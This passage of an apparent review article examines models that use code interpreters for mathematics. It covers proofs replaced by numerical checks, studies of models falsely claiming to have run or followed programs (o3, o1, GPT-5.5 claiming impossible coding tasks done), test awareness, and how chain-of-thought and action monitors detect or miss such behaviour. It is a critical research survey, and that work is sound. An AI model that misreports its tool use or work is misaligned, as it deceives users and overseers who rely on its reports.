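Its second program counted 42 colorings left unchanged by each of the eight reflections through opposite beads, and 26 by each of the eight through the gaps, for a total of 544. This gives $(2272 + 544)/32 = 88$.

The model then checked the result by listing all 2,206 allowed colorings of the full necklace and grouping those that match after a rotation or flip, which gave 88 groups. This check doesn't use Burnside's lemma or the reflection counts, so it could have exposed a mistake in either. Five more calls tested the counts by other methods.

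The model's solution is sound, although it never derived 42 or 26 in prose. There are only 65,536 ways to color 16 beads, and its short program tried them all, so anyone who agrees that the program is correct can accept the answer.

The comparison suggests that a check is of little use if it relies on the same assumption as the result. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that models should run code early, because it covers a single problem that Cheng and colleagues chose as an illustration, and training changed more about the model than when it runs code. Lin and Xu also found no gain in accuracy from training a model to use code earlier.

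### Checks in place of a proof

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studies solutions in which the programs run correctly but the reasoning is incomplete. It defines tool-induced myopia as a narrowing of the model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may test cases instead of proving a general claim, skip a derivation, or stop once the code returns a plausible answer. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the necessary derivation.

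Their main example asks for the minimum of

$$\frac{a}{b^3+4} + \frac{b}{c^3+4} + \frac{c}{d^3+4} + \frac{d}{a^3+4},$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are non-negative and add up to 4. The model with Python first noted that the sum is 1 if only one variable is nonzero and 0.8 if all four are equal. A numerical check then gave 2/3, with two neighboring variables at 2 and the others at 0. Further checks, including random sampling, found nothing smaller, and the model concluded that 2/3 is the minimum.

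That is correct, but random sampling can't rule out a smaller value somewhere else. A proof needs an inequality that holds everywhere, and one is available. For any $b \ge 0$,

$$\frac{1}{b^3+4} - \left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{b}{12}\right) = \frac{b(b+1)(b-2)^2}{12(b^3+4)} \ge 0.$$

Applying this to each of the four fractions shows that the sum is at least

$$1 - \frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{12}.$$

Since $a + c$ and $b + d$ add up to 4, their product is at most 4, so the sum is at least 2/3.

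Fatahi Bayat and colleagues contrast the numerical search with the same model's text-only solution. Neither is a proof, although the text-only solution looks more like one. At least in the shortened form they print, the text-only solution finds the only *symmetric* critical point inside the allowed region (all four variables equal 1), then turns to the boundary without ruling out other critical points inside.

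In other examples, the model had nearly everything it needed for a proof. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. A script tested starting numbers $n$ up to some limit and found solutions at 1, 2 and 6, and the model said this strongly suggested there were no others. One inequality would have proved it. The sum of the two products is at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$, and the third product is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$, so they can be equal only if $n^2 - 3n - 18 \le 0$, which means $n \le 6$. The model had already written down this quadratic as an equation while solving one of the cases.

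o4-mini had a question about a "lame king", which moves like a chess king but can't move within its column. How many squares of a 7 × 7 board can it visit, starting in a corner and never repeating a square? The model noted that every move changes the column by one, claimed without proof that 43 is the limit, and mentioned a computer search as one way to find such a path. But its first observation leads straight to a proof. The king alternates between odd and even columns, and the even columns have only 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 squares in the odd ones.

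Claude Opus 4's transcript is the clearest case of a model relying on too few examples. The problem asked for a formula that holds for every $n \ge 2$. The model spent much of its attempt fixing programs, found that $2^{n-1} - n$ matched for $n = 2$, 3 and 4, and set out to check the pattern further instead of proving it.

### Measuring the effect

To measure how common this is, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems. They had GPT-5 pick out problems where Python would help but wouldn't be enough without further reasoning. About 86% of the problems come from the harder part of Omni-MATH. They set aside 1,000 problems for testing and used the rest to develop a remedy.

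They tested seven models with and without their developers' own code interpreters, using four measures:

- final-answer accuracy
- win rate, which is how often GPT-5 preferred one version's solution to the other's after scoring both for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation
- miss rate, which is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks
- a step score from a process reward model, a small model trained on about 800,000 labeled steps to detect mistakes

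The last three measures cover only solutions with a correct final answer. Each pair of figures below gives the text-only percentage first and the Python percentage second. The last column gives the share of problems on which the model ran any code.

| Model | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step score | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 93.0 / 88.9 | 16.4 |
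| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 54.4 / 45.6 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 88.6 / 85.9 | 25.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 73.6 / 67.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 57.5 / 50.2 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 65.0 / 68.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 54.6 / 45.4 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 81.5 / 78.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 77.9 / 57.8 | 99.8 |

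On average, Python raised accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%, while the other three measures got worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" when models have the tool.

The table doesn't support the word "consistently". The paper describes tool-induced myopia as accuracy holding steady or rising while all three reasoning measures worsen. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this description, though GPT-4.1-mini also fits if its 1.3-point loss of accuracy counts as holding steady. The judge preferred solutions written with Python to those written without it for two models, slightly for o4-mini and clearly for Claude Opus 4. These two models also gained the most accuracy. Claude ran code on almost every problem, so it should have been the clearest example if running code weakens reasoning.

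The win rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash could differ from an even split by chance. If both solutions in a pair had to be correct, there were at most 246 pairs for GPT-4.1 and 243 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the standard error is at least 3.2 points and neither win rate is more than 1.4 standard errors from 50%. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 clearly did worse with Python by this measure, and Claude clearly did better.

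The paper's headline figure, that text-only solutions win "up to 41.5% more often", comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose text-only solutions won 58.6% of comparisons, against 41.4% for its solutions with Python available. But with Python available, the model ran code on only 16.4% of problems. If that share also holds for the compared pairs, and the solutions where it ran no code won half of their comparisons, the win rate with Python would have been 41.8% even if every solution that used code had lost. That is slightly above the actual 41.4%, so reliance on code output can't easily explain the whole loss. Chance may account for part of it, or offering the tool may have changed how the model wrote even when it ran no code, as seems to have happened with the Qwen3 models.

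The increase in missing steps is the most consistent result, appearing in all seven models, but it is small, between 0.7 and 5.0 points. Part of it may come from a difference in which problems are measured. With Python, o4-mini solved 193 more of the 1,000 problems, and these were probably harder for it. If each version's miss rate covers all of its own correct solutions, a miss rate of 52.5% on the extra problems would explain o4-mini's whole increase, with no change on the others. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also counts steps as missing when a valid solution takes a different route from the reference. Even without tools, every model lacked more than a third of the reference steps.

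The step scores are the weakest evidence. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0 and GPT-5 scored 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's known trouble with long, self-correcting solutions. A scorer trained on written mathematics may also undervalue code and the remarks around it. Claude's transcript contains many remarks about fixing its program, which aren't proof steps. That could explain why Claude's step score fell by 20 points with Python, even though GPT-5 preferred Claude's Python solutions.

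GPT-5 was one of the models tested in the study, and it also selected the problems, marked the answers, compared the solutions and listed the missing steps. Most of the evidence therefore depends on one model's judgments of reasoning quality. This is a larger concern than favoritism toward its own writing, because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model. The judging instructions also break ties in favor of clearer reasoning, which may help a solution written entirely in prose.

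### More calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped solutions by the number of calls (0–3, 4–7, 8–11, and 12 or more). For most models, the judge preferred the text-only solution more often as the number of calls rose, and the other two reasoning measures generally worsened. The length and complexity of the programs made little difference.

This is suggestive, but models may make more calls when they are stuck. Comparing two solutions to the same problem partly controls for this, but a model may still get stuck on only one of the attempts. A better test would randomly limit the number of calls on the same problems.

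GPT-5 also labeled errors in solutions where both versions had reached the correct answer. With Python, logic errors became more common in all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and unsupported assumptions became more common in six. The paper also reports more strategy errors and fewer calculation errors, but strategy errors increased in four models and decreased in three, while calculation errors decreased in four and increased in three. The evidence that unjustified steps increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general shift from arithmetic mistakes to reasoning failures.

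People read the transcripts in only one part of the study. They considered solutions that had the right answer but were judged worse than the text-only version and contained steps that the process reward model flagged. For each model, they took the ten of these solutions with the highest miss rates. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of the selected solutions, or about 38 of 70.

This confirms that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common it is, because the researchers chose the solutions that looked worst. The other 32 or so looked just as bad by the automatic measures but didn't have the problem. It would help to know how often the worst text-only solutions skip an equally important step.

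Weaker models often announced the shortcut with phrases such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5 tended to replace the derivation with a program's output without saying so. OpenAI doesn't show users the full chain of thought of GPT-5 or o4-mini, so for these two models the study measures only what a reader can check, and a derivation missing from their solutions may still have been part of their reasoning.

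### Two remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. For the first, they added one sentence after the problem, written as if the model were telling itself to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically.

The second is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. To make the rejected ones, the researchers had the same model rewrite passages that followed a block of code so that the reasoning relied on the code's output and skipped steps. Both solutions in a pair had the correct answer, so the training targeted the reasoning.

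| GPT-4.1 on PYMATH | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24.6% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 88.6 |
| With Python | 27.0% | 45.6% | 49.9% | 85.9 |
| With Python and the added sentence | 25.1% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 82.9 |
| With Python after preference training | 27.6% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 83.3 |

The added sentence made the judge prefer the solutions more often, but it removed most of the accuracy gained from Python. Preference training improved the win rate and the miss rate without that loss. Its 0.6-point gain in accuracy over the ordinary model with Python amounts to six problems out of 1,000, so it could easily be chance. Both remedies lowered the step score further, which is either evidence against them or another reason to distrust that measure.

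The model may also have learned from the training to avoid certain wording. The instructions for writing the rejected solutions included suggested phrases such as "a straightforward numerical check shows that", which also appears in the minimization example. A model could learn to drop such phrases and still skip the argument. People could test this by auditing solutions from before and after training, but the paper's human audit covers only the original models.

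### Verification, backtracking and working backward

In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (June 2026), Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues looked for four habits in code-based solutions: verifying intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. They had a larger Qwen model label the responses of three smaller models to symbolic puzzles.

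Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models, solved 66.5% of the puzzles. At least 96% of its responses contained verification, subgoals and working backward, and 44% contained backtracking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 36.2% and backtracked in 9% of responses, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 10.3% and backtracked in 7%. But comparing three models can't show that these habits caused the difference in solve rates, especially since only Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model.

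The training experiments are a better test. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues started with the ReTool method and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the imitation examples to include the four habits. They then trained each model on either the original or the rewritten examples, and afterwards with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of 500 easier competition problems.

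| Model | Original examples | Examples with the four habits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The paper reports a relative gain of 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which amounts to 4.8 percentage points. Qwen3-8B lost 8.4 points in accuracy, even though Payoungkhamdee and colleagues confirmed that it showed the intended habits after training. They suggest that the rewritten examples made its responses too short and suppressed words such as "wait" and "check", which it normally used often.

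These results are compatible with tool-induced myopia, because Payoungkhamdee and colleagues measured accuracy and the presence of habits, not whether the solutions were complete. They count "Let's verify numerically" as an example of verification, although Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list it among the phrases that often come just before a skipped proof.

Both attempts at the necklace problem ended with a check in code, so a reader couldn't tell them apart by counting checks. The reader has to ask whether each check could have exposed a mistake and whether it covers every case the answer depends on.

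## Tests of whether models report their code use truthfully

Most users see an answer and perhaps a short account of how the model reached it. That account can describe a program that never ran, in which case the user has no real check to judge.

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about $n^2 + 1$ with "I counted them with a Python loop and got 400." The model could write that sentence whether the harness ran the loop, the model worked from remainders, or it guessed. Checking the number doesn't reveal which happened, because 400 is correct in all three cases. A block of code followed by output doesn't show that the code ran either, since a model can write both as ordinary text.

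The harness's log of tool calls shows whether a model ran code, because only the harness can start a program. If the log has no entry, no program ran. Otherwise, a reader can compare the recorded output with the model's answer. The conversation alone isn't enough evidence, because invented output can look exactly like real output there.

A log can confirm that a model called a tool, but not that the call served its apparent purpose, so a response can mislead even when the call is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviors it measures. Earlier OpenAI research had found this behavior in GPT-5.1.

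### o3 without a code tool

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and published its findings in April 2025. People and automated investigators (models instructed to probe o3) held more than 1,000 conversations with it. o3 often claimed to have run programs, but every such claim was false because it had no code tool in these conversations. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

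In one conversation, the user asked for a random 512-bit prime number, which has about 154 digits. o3 supplied a number and said it had tested it with a Python program. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a mistake in copying the number.

This request is unusually good at exposing an invented code run. Only about one in 140 numbers of that size ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime, so a model that makes up the digits will almost always fail, and a computer can detect the failure in under a second. Most requests offer no such test. Even here, the user could check whether the number was prime but not whether o3 had run Python. A prime that o3 remembered from its training data would have passed the check even though its claim to have run Python was false.

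The 71 transcripts show that o3 made false claims in more than one conversation, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does so in ordinary use, because the investigators were looking for false claims and pressed o3 when they found one.

### Invention and deliberate deception

A model's false claim to have run code is deliberate deception in the ordinary sense only if the model noted in its reasoning that it skipped the step. It may instead make up the run, writing a plausible sentence that nothing in its reasoning contradicts.

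The models' claims to have run code on a laptop look like invention rather than deliberate lies. They would make poor lies, because they are absurd and a user has no reason to trust a laptop more than a sandbox. Programmers often write, truthfully, that they ran something on their own machine, and a model that continues text as a helpful programmer would could easily produce the same sentence.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition doesn't require intent, so the deception rates OpenAI reports can include both deliberate and unintentional false claims. Telling them apart requires reading the chain of thought, which is good evidence only if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

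### Asking a model to carry out a program by hand

Halstead and Westover looked for cases where the reasoning does contradict the answer. They gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, a short Python program that factors 6,340,427 by trying each possible divisor in turn. They told the model to follow the program exactly, skip nothing, and then say whether it had skipped anything. A comment in the code suggested that the number was prime, but it is 1,861 × 3,407.

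In the conversation Halstead and Westover describe, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning showed it reaching an answer by a few rough checks, recognizing that it had skipped steps, and deciding to tell the user the opposite. They say they picked this example because it was so blatant. If the summary is accurate, the example shows that deliberate deception can happen, but not how often.

They counted responses only for two other models, o1-preview and o1, with about 30 attempts at each of five versions of the prompt. The table shows how many responses admitted skipping steps, how many falsely claimed to have followed the program, and how many did neither (including attempts that failed because of usage limits).

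| Version of the prompt | o1-preview: admitted / false claim / neither | o1: admitted / false claim / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Comment gives the number itself as the expected output | 19 / 3 / 9 | 0 / 9 / 21 |
| Same comment, final question reworded | 19 / 9 / 2 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| Comment calls the number prime | 11 / 12 / 7 | 1 / 26 / 3 |
| No comment | 3 / 15 / 12 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| No comment, answer required in two parts | 8 / 22 / 0 | 2 / 28 / 0 |

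In total, o1-preview made 61 false claims in 151 attempts (40%), and o1 made 123 in 150 (82%). Halstead and Westover report much lower rates in their text, 6.7% and 27%, which don't match their counts. The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. When o1 said anything about its method, it almost never admitted to skipping a step.

However, these are five variations on one request about one number. A false claim could also be an honest mistake. The program reaches the factor 1,861 after 1,860 trial divisions, and a model that wrote out all of them but made an error on the last would also report that the number was prime and that it had skipped nothing. Writing out the divisions would take roughly 18,600 tokens at ten per division, so the length of each attempt's reasoning would help show whether the model had done them.

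The request itself may also contribute to the false claim. Halstead and Westover wonder whether a model could read a demand for some 2,500 manual checks (counting divisors up to the square root of the number) as an invitation to play along. The claim would still be false, but less sinister. Another of their prompts, which is closer to the o3 case, tells the model to run a program rather than simulate it, and then to certify that it did. They report that this also seemed to elicit false claims, but give no counts.

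### Three possible causes

One proposed cause of false reports is training that rewards the answer and ignores the model's account of how it got there. ReTool's reward, for example, depended only on the final answer, so falsely claiming "I ran this in Python" carried no penalty. Halstead and Westover make a stronger argument about deliberative alignment, a method in which OpenAI first trains a model on examples of reasoning about its written rules of conduct, then uses reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a grading model scores the response without seeing the chain of thought. They argue that if the user demanded a particular method and the model used another, the grader will tend to give a higher score when the model falsely claims to have used the requested method than when it admits it didn't, provided the answer looks right.

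They expected a model that had been through this second stage to make more false claims. To test this, they compared o1 with o1-preview, which they understood OpenAI had trained without the stage. The counts matched their expectation, but they acknowledge that o1 may have had other additional training, so the comparison can't show that the second stage caused the difference.

They observed that o3-mini made fewer false claims without the comment that the number was prime, and they suggest the comment had made the model more confident that the full procedure would give the same answer. The counts in the table don't support this part of their argument. The third and fourth rows differ only in that comment, and without it, o1-preview made slightly more false claims (15, up from 12) and far fewer admissions (3, down from 11), while o1's false claims rose from 26 to 30.

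OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network or hardware access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return error codes, or removed an image that the user was asking about. GPT-5 then made far fewer false claims than o3 in tests of the same kinds. This is more evidence that rewards affect how truthfully models report their work, although GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

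A second possible cause is that the model can't see its earlier reasoning. When a user asks a follow-up question, OpenAI's reasoning models receive the previous questions and answers but not the chain of thought behind them. When o3 was asked how it tested the prime, it would have had only its own earlier reply to go on, and could easily have made up an account to fit that reply. This could explain the story about a copying mistake, but not a false claim in a first reply or the results with o1, where the question about skipped steps was part of the original prompt and the reasoning was still in the context. Researchers could test this hypothesis by asking identical follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning kept and with it removed.

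Third, a model that has learned to solve problems by writing a program and reading the output may continue to do so out of habit when nothing runs the program. Cheng and colleagues tested this most directly, by changing the training examples and keeping the base model the same. After training only on tool-using trajectories, their 4B model invented program output when it had no tool, and its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell by 20 points. Mixing text-only examples into the training data recovered most of the loss and cut the share of attempts that ran out of tokens from 44% to 19%.

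Deception is a bad explanation for this result. The invented output appeared in the model's working, where there was no user to deceive, and the model's answers got worse because it treated that output as real. The experiment therefore shows that training with tools is enough to produce invented code runs, even without a reward for deceiving anyone.

It doesn't prove that o3's claims had the same origin, since o3 made them in its replies and OpenAI trained it differently. But OpenAI trained o3 to use Python during its reasoning, and Transluce then tested it without Python, which is a similar mismatch between training and testing. Habit and rewards could also both contribute, since a model might claim out of habit to have run code when it hadn't, and training that never penalizes the claim would leave the habit in place.

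### Rates in later models

OpenAI has since published rates of deceptive responses for several of its models. The table combines figures from the GPT-5 system card and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. All the GPT-5 models in the table are the "thinking" versions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
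| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Question about a missing image, flexible answer format | 87% | 9% | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Same, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The GPT-5 card doesn't split the missing-image test by answer format, so its figures for that test aren't directly comparable with later figures. OpenAI also warns that rates for older models can vary between cards.

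The broken-browser test shows a large and lasting improvement. When the browser failed, o3 gave a deceptive response in most cases, and each of the three later models did so in about a tenth. The test covers search rather than code, but the situation is similar because the model needs a result that the tool hasn't returned.

OpenAI's tests closely resemble its training, though, so some of the improvement may be specific to these situations. AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that have no proper answer, provides a more independent check. GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This improvement is much smaller than the fall from 61% to 11%.

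The coding test is the most relevant to claims about running programs. Its failure rate fell from 47% to 17% with GPT-5, then rose to 25.6% with GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to tasks that didn't match the code the model had been given. In those cases, GPT-5.2 tended to build the missing software from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't just claim success. That seems fair, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the extra failures were of this kind.

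OpenAI has a similar explanation for the results with missing images. Some prompts demanded output such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of reporting that there was no image. An invented integer is a false answer, but hardly a deliberate attempt to deceive. The rate also rose by 20 points when the format was flexible, so strict formats explain only part of the increase.

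The rates for ChatGPT conversations come from a monitor, a model that reads the chain of thought and flags deceptive responses. OpenAI counts false statements about which tools ran or what they returned, but also invented citations, overconfident answers and claims to be working in the background, so the rates cover much more than code. In a validation set for the GPT-5 tests, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it flagged 84% of deceptive conversations. The share of correct flags would be lower in ordinary traffic if deception is rarer there, because false alarms would make up more of the flags. Even so, the rise to 7.7% with GPT-5.1 and the fall to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 are large, and the rise shows that the rate can go up from one model to the next.

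OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the most worrying recent result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This is a different test from the coding test in the table, so the 29% can't be compared with the figures in that row. GPT-5.5 didn't act deceptively in Apollo's other tests of covert action, which suggests a specific problem with admitting failure at programming rather than a general tendency to deceive.

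Results on ordinary use were less clear. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new final replies to real ChatGPT conversations and found some kinds of deception more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common. Invented facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. In a similar exercise using its own staff's coding sessions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. Nearly all the misbehavior in that exercise was low in severity.

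Models may also behave better in tests than in everyday use if they recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo found no consistent link between awareness and honesty within individual tests, but couldn't rule out that the model behaves better when tested. GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate signs of test awareness in 22.1% of samples.

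False claims of this kind have become less common since o3, but the improvement has been uneven, and false claims of finished programming work have increased again in some newer models. None of these tests repeats Transluce's conversations, in which the model had no code tool and users asked how it had got its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. For a single answer, the log is better evidence than a low average rate of false claims, because it can show whether the program in question ran.

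## Experiments on monitoring models that use tools

An overseer can tell from the harness's log whether a program ran, but often also needs to know whether the model based its answer on the output. Suppose one model answers the earlier question about $n^2 + 1$ by counting with a loop, and reports 400. Another remembers 400 from its training data, then runs the same loop. The code, the output and the final answer are identical. An overseer could tell the two attempts apart only from the chain of thought, and only if the second model wrote there that it already knew the answer.

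### What an overseer can read

An overseer may see all or only some of a trajectory: the chain of thought, the code, the program output and the final answer. The code and output record exactly what ran, as long as the harness keeps its log where the model's programs can't change it. They don't show why the model ran the code. The chain of thought may give the reason, but the model generates it as text, so it can be incomplete or wrong.

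How much a monitor needs to see the model's reasoning depends on the behavior. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to recognize from actions alone, because a faulty program looks the same whether the model wrote the fault by mistake or on purpose.

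Long trajectories are also slow to review. An average attempt by the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on many short programs comes to about 28,000 words, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Reading that at ordinary speed takes nearly two hours, not including the time needed to check the programs. Developers therefore use other models as monitors.

Overseers outside the company often get only a summary of the reasoning, and sometimes they get no summary. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

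### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behavior is monitorable if a monitor can detect it from the information the monitor receives. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the other in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

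In the example with two models, a monitor that has the log can always tell whether a model ran the loop, so running code is perfectly monitorable. The second model's chain of thought is unfaithful if it attributes the answer to the loop, but the monitor's perfect score at detecting whether the loop ran doesn't reveal this. Conversely, a model could describe its reasoning faithfully, and the monitor could still fail because it doesn't understand the mathematics.

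Li and colleagues' first experiment looks for this second kind of failure. They gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 200 pieces of code and asked whether each had a security flaw. They then found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with identifying a flaw, and suppressed it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 test cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.051). The result suggests that the stated reasoning had something to do with the answer, but Li and colleagues don't claim that it proves the reasoning faithful.

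A jury of three OpenAI models then judged DeepSeek-14B's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its judgments matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

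One of these analyses concerned a C function that sets aside $2n + 1$ bytes for two copies of a string of length $n$ and the null character that marks the end. DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside the string would make the function underestimate the length and write past the end of that memory. The jury accepted this claim, but the commands that copy the string stop at the same null character as the command that measures it, so the copies still fit.

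The jury's 11-point shortfall could be due to chance, since there were only 59 cases, so the safest conclusion is that it did no better than the simple rule. Its task was also harder than many monitoring tasks because it had to judge whether a technical argument was right, not just whether the model had cheated. Two human experts with the same information agreed only moderately. Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor with its own tools might do better. In the string example, running the function on a string containing a null character would have helped expose the error.

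Their other experiment shows how a monitor can succeed without relying on the reasoning. They added a false hint to general-knowledge and science questions, saying that an expert endorsed one of the wrong answers. GPT-5.4 had to identify when the hint had changed DeepSeek-14B's answer, and it got all 22 cases right. But in this set, DeepSeek-14B gave the hinted answer whenever its answer changed and the correct answer otherwise. Since GPT-5.4 was also given the correct answer, it could have scored 22 out of 22 without reading the chain of thought.

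DeepSeek-14B read code in these experiments but didn't run any. The experiments still suggest two controls for any test of monitoring a model that uses an interpreter: a simple rule that the monitor has to beat, and a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) instead rate the text itself. A model scores each chain of thought for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tests. For a model that runs code, coverage depends on whether the reader also gets the programs and their output. A chain of thought with the line "the search gives 940" covers very little if the reader can't see the search. Emmons and colleagues intend their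 measure to complement tests with models that deliberately evade oversight.

### How OpenAI tests monitors

OpenAI's standard tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025). As the Astra card describes them, one model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. The tests come in three kinds:

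- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

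Process tests would suit mathematics with Python especially well. A test could require the monitor to determine whether the model proved a general claim or only checked individual cases, which is the distinction behind tool-induced myopia.

The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of actual cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of other attempts that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives the formula:

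$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

Suppose a monitor reads 200 coding attempts, 50 of which cheat. It flags 40 of the cheating attempts and 15 of the 150 honest ones. Its TPR is 0.8 and its TNR is 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would classify 75% of these attempts correctly but would score 0, because its TPR is 0. Flagging at random can score at most 0.25 on average.

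The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in practice. In the example, 40 of the 55 flags are correct. If only one attempt in 1,000 involved cheating, the same monitor would flag about 8 cheating attempts and 1,000 honest ones in every 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes monitorability as a property of the model being monitored, independent of the monitor's abilities, whereas Li and colleagues define it relative to a particular kind of monitor. Their definition fits the measurements better, because every g-mean² score comes from a particular monitor, and a better monitor could score higher on the same trajectories.

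OpenAI compares monitors with three levels of access. A chain-of-thought-only monitor sees the user's input and the reasoning. An action-only monitor sees the input, the tool calls with their results, and the final output. A full-context monitor sees all of these. OpenAI says that with Astra, as in the work of Guan and colleagues, monitors that read the reasoning, alone or with the actions, did substantially better than action-only monitors. Monitorability also generally rose as the chain of thought got longer.

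At least three tests in the Astra card involve code or tools. In Impossible Coding Tasks, the monitor looks for cases where the model used a workaround instead of a real solution. In SHADE-Arena, a model works on an ordinary assignment while also pursuing a hidden one. Confirmation Consent concerns whether the model got the user's approval before taking actions such as running code or changing files. Other tests use health questions or encoded science questions.

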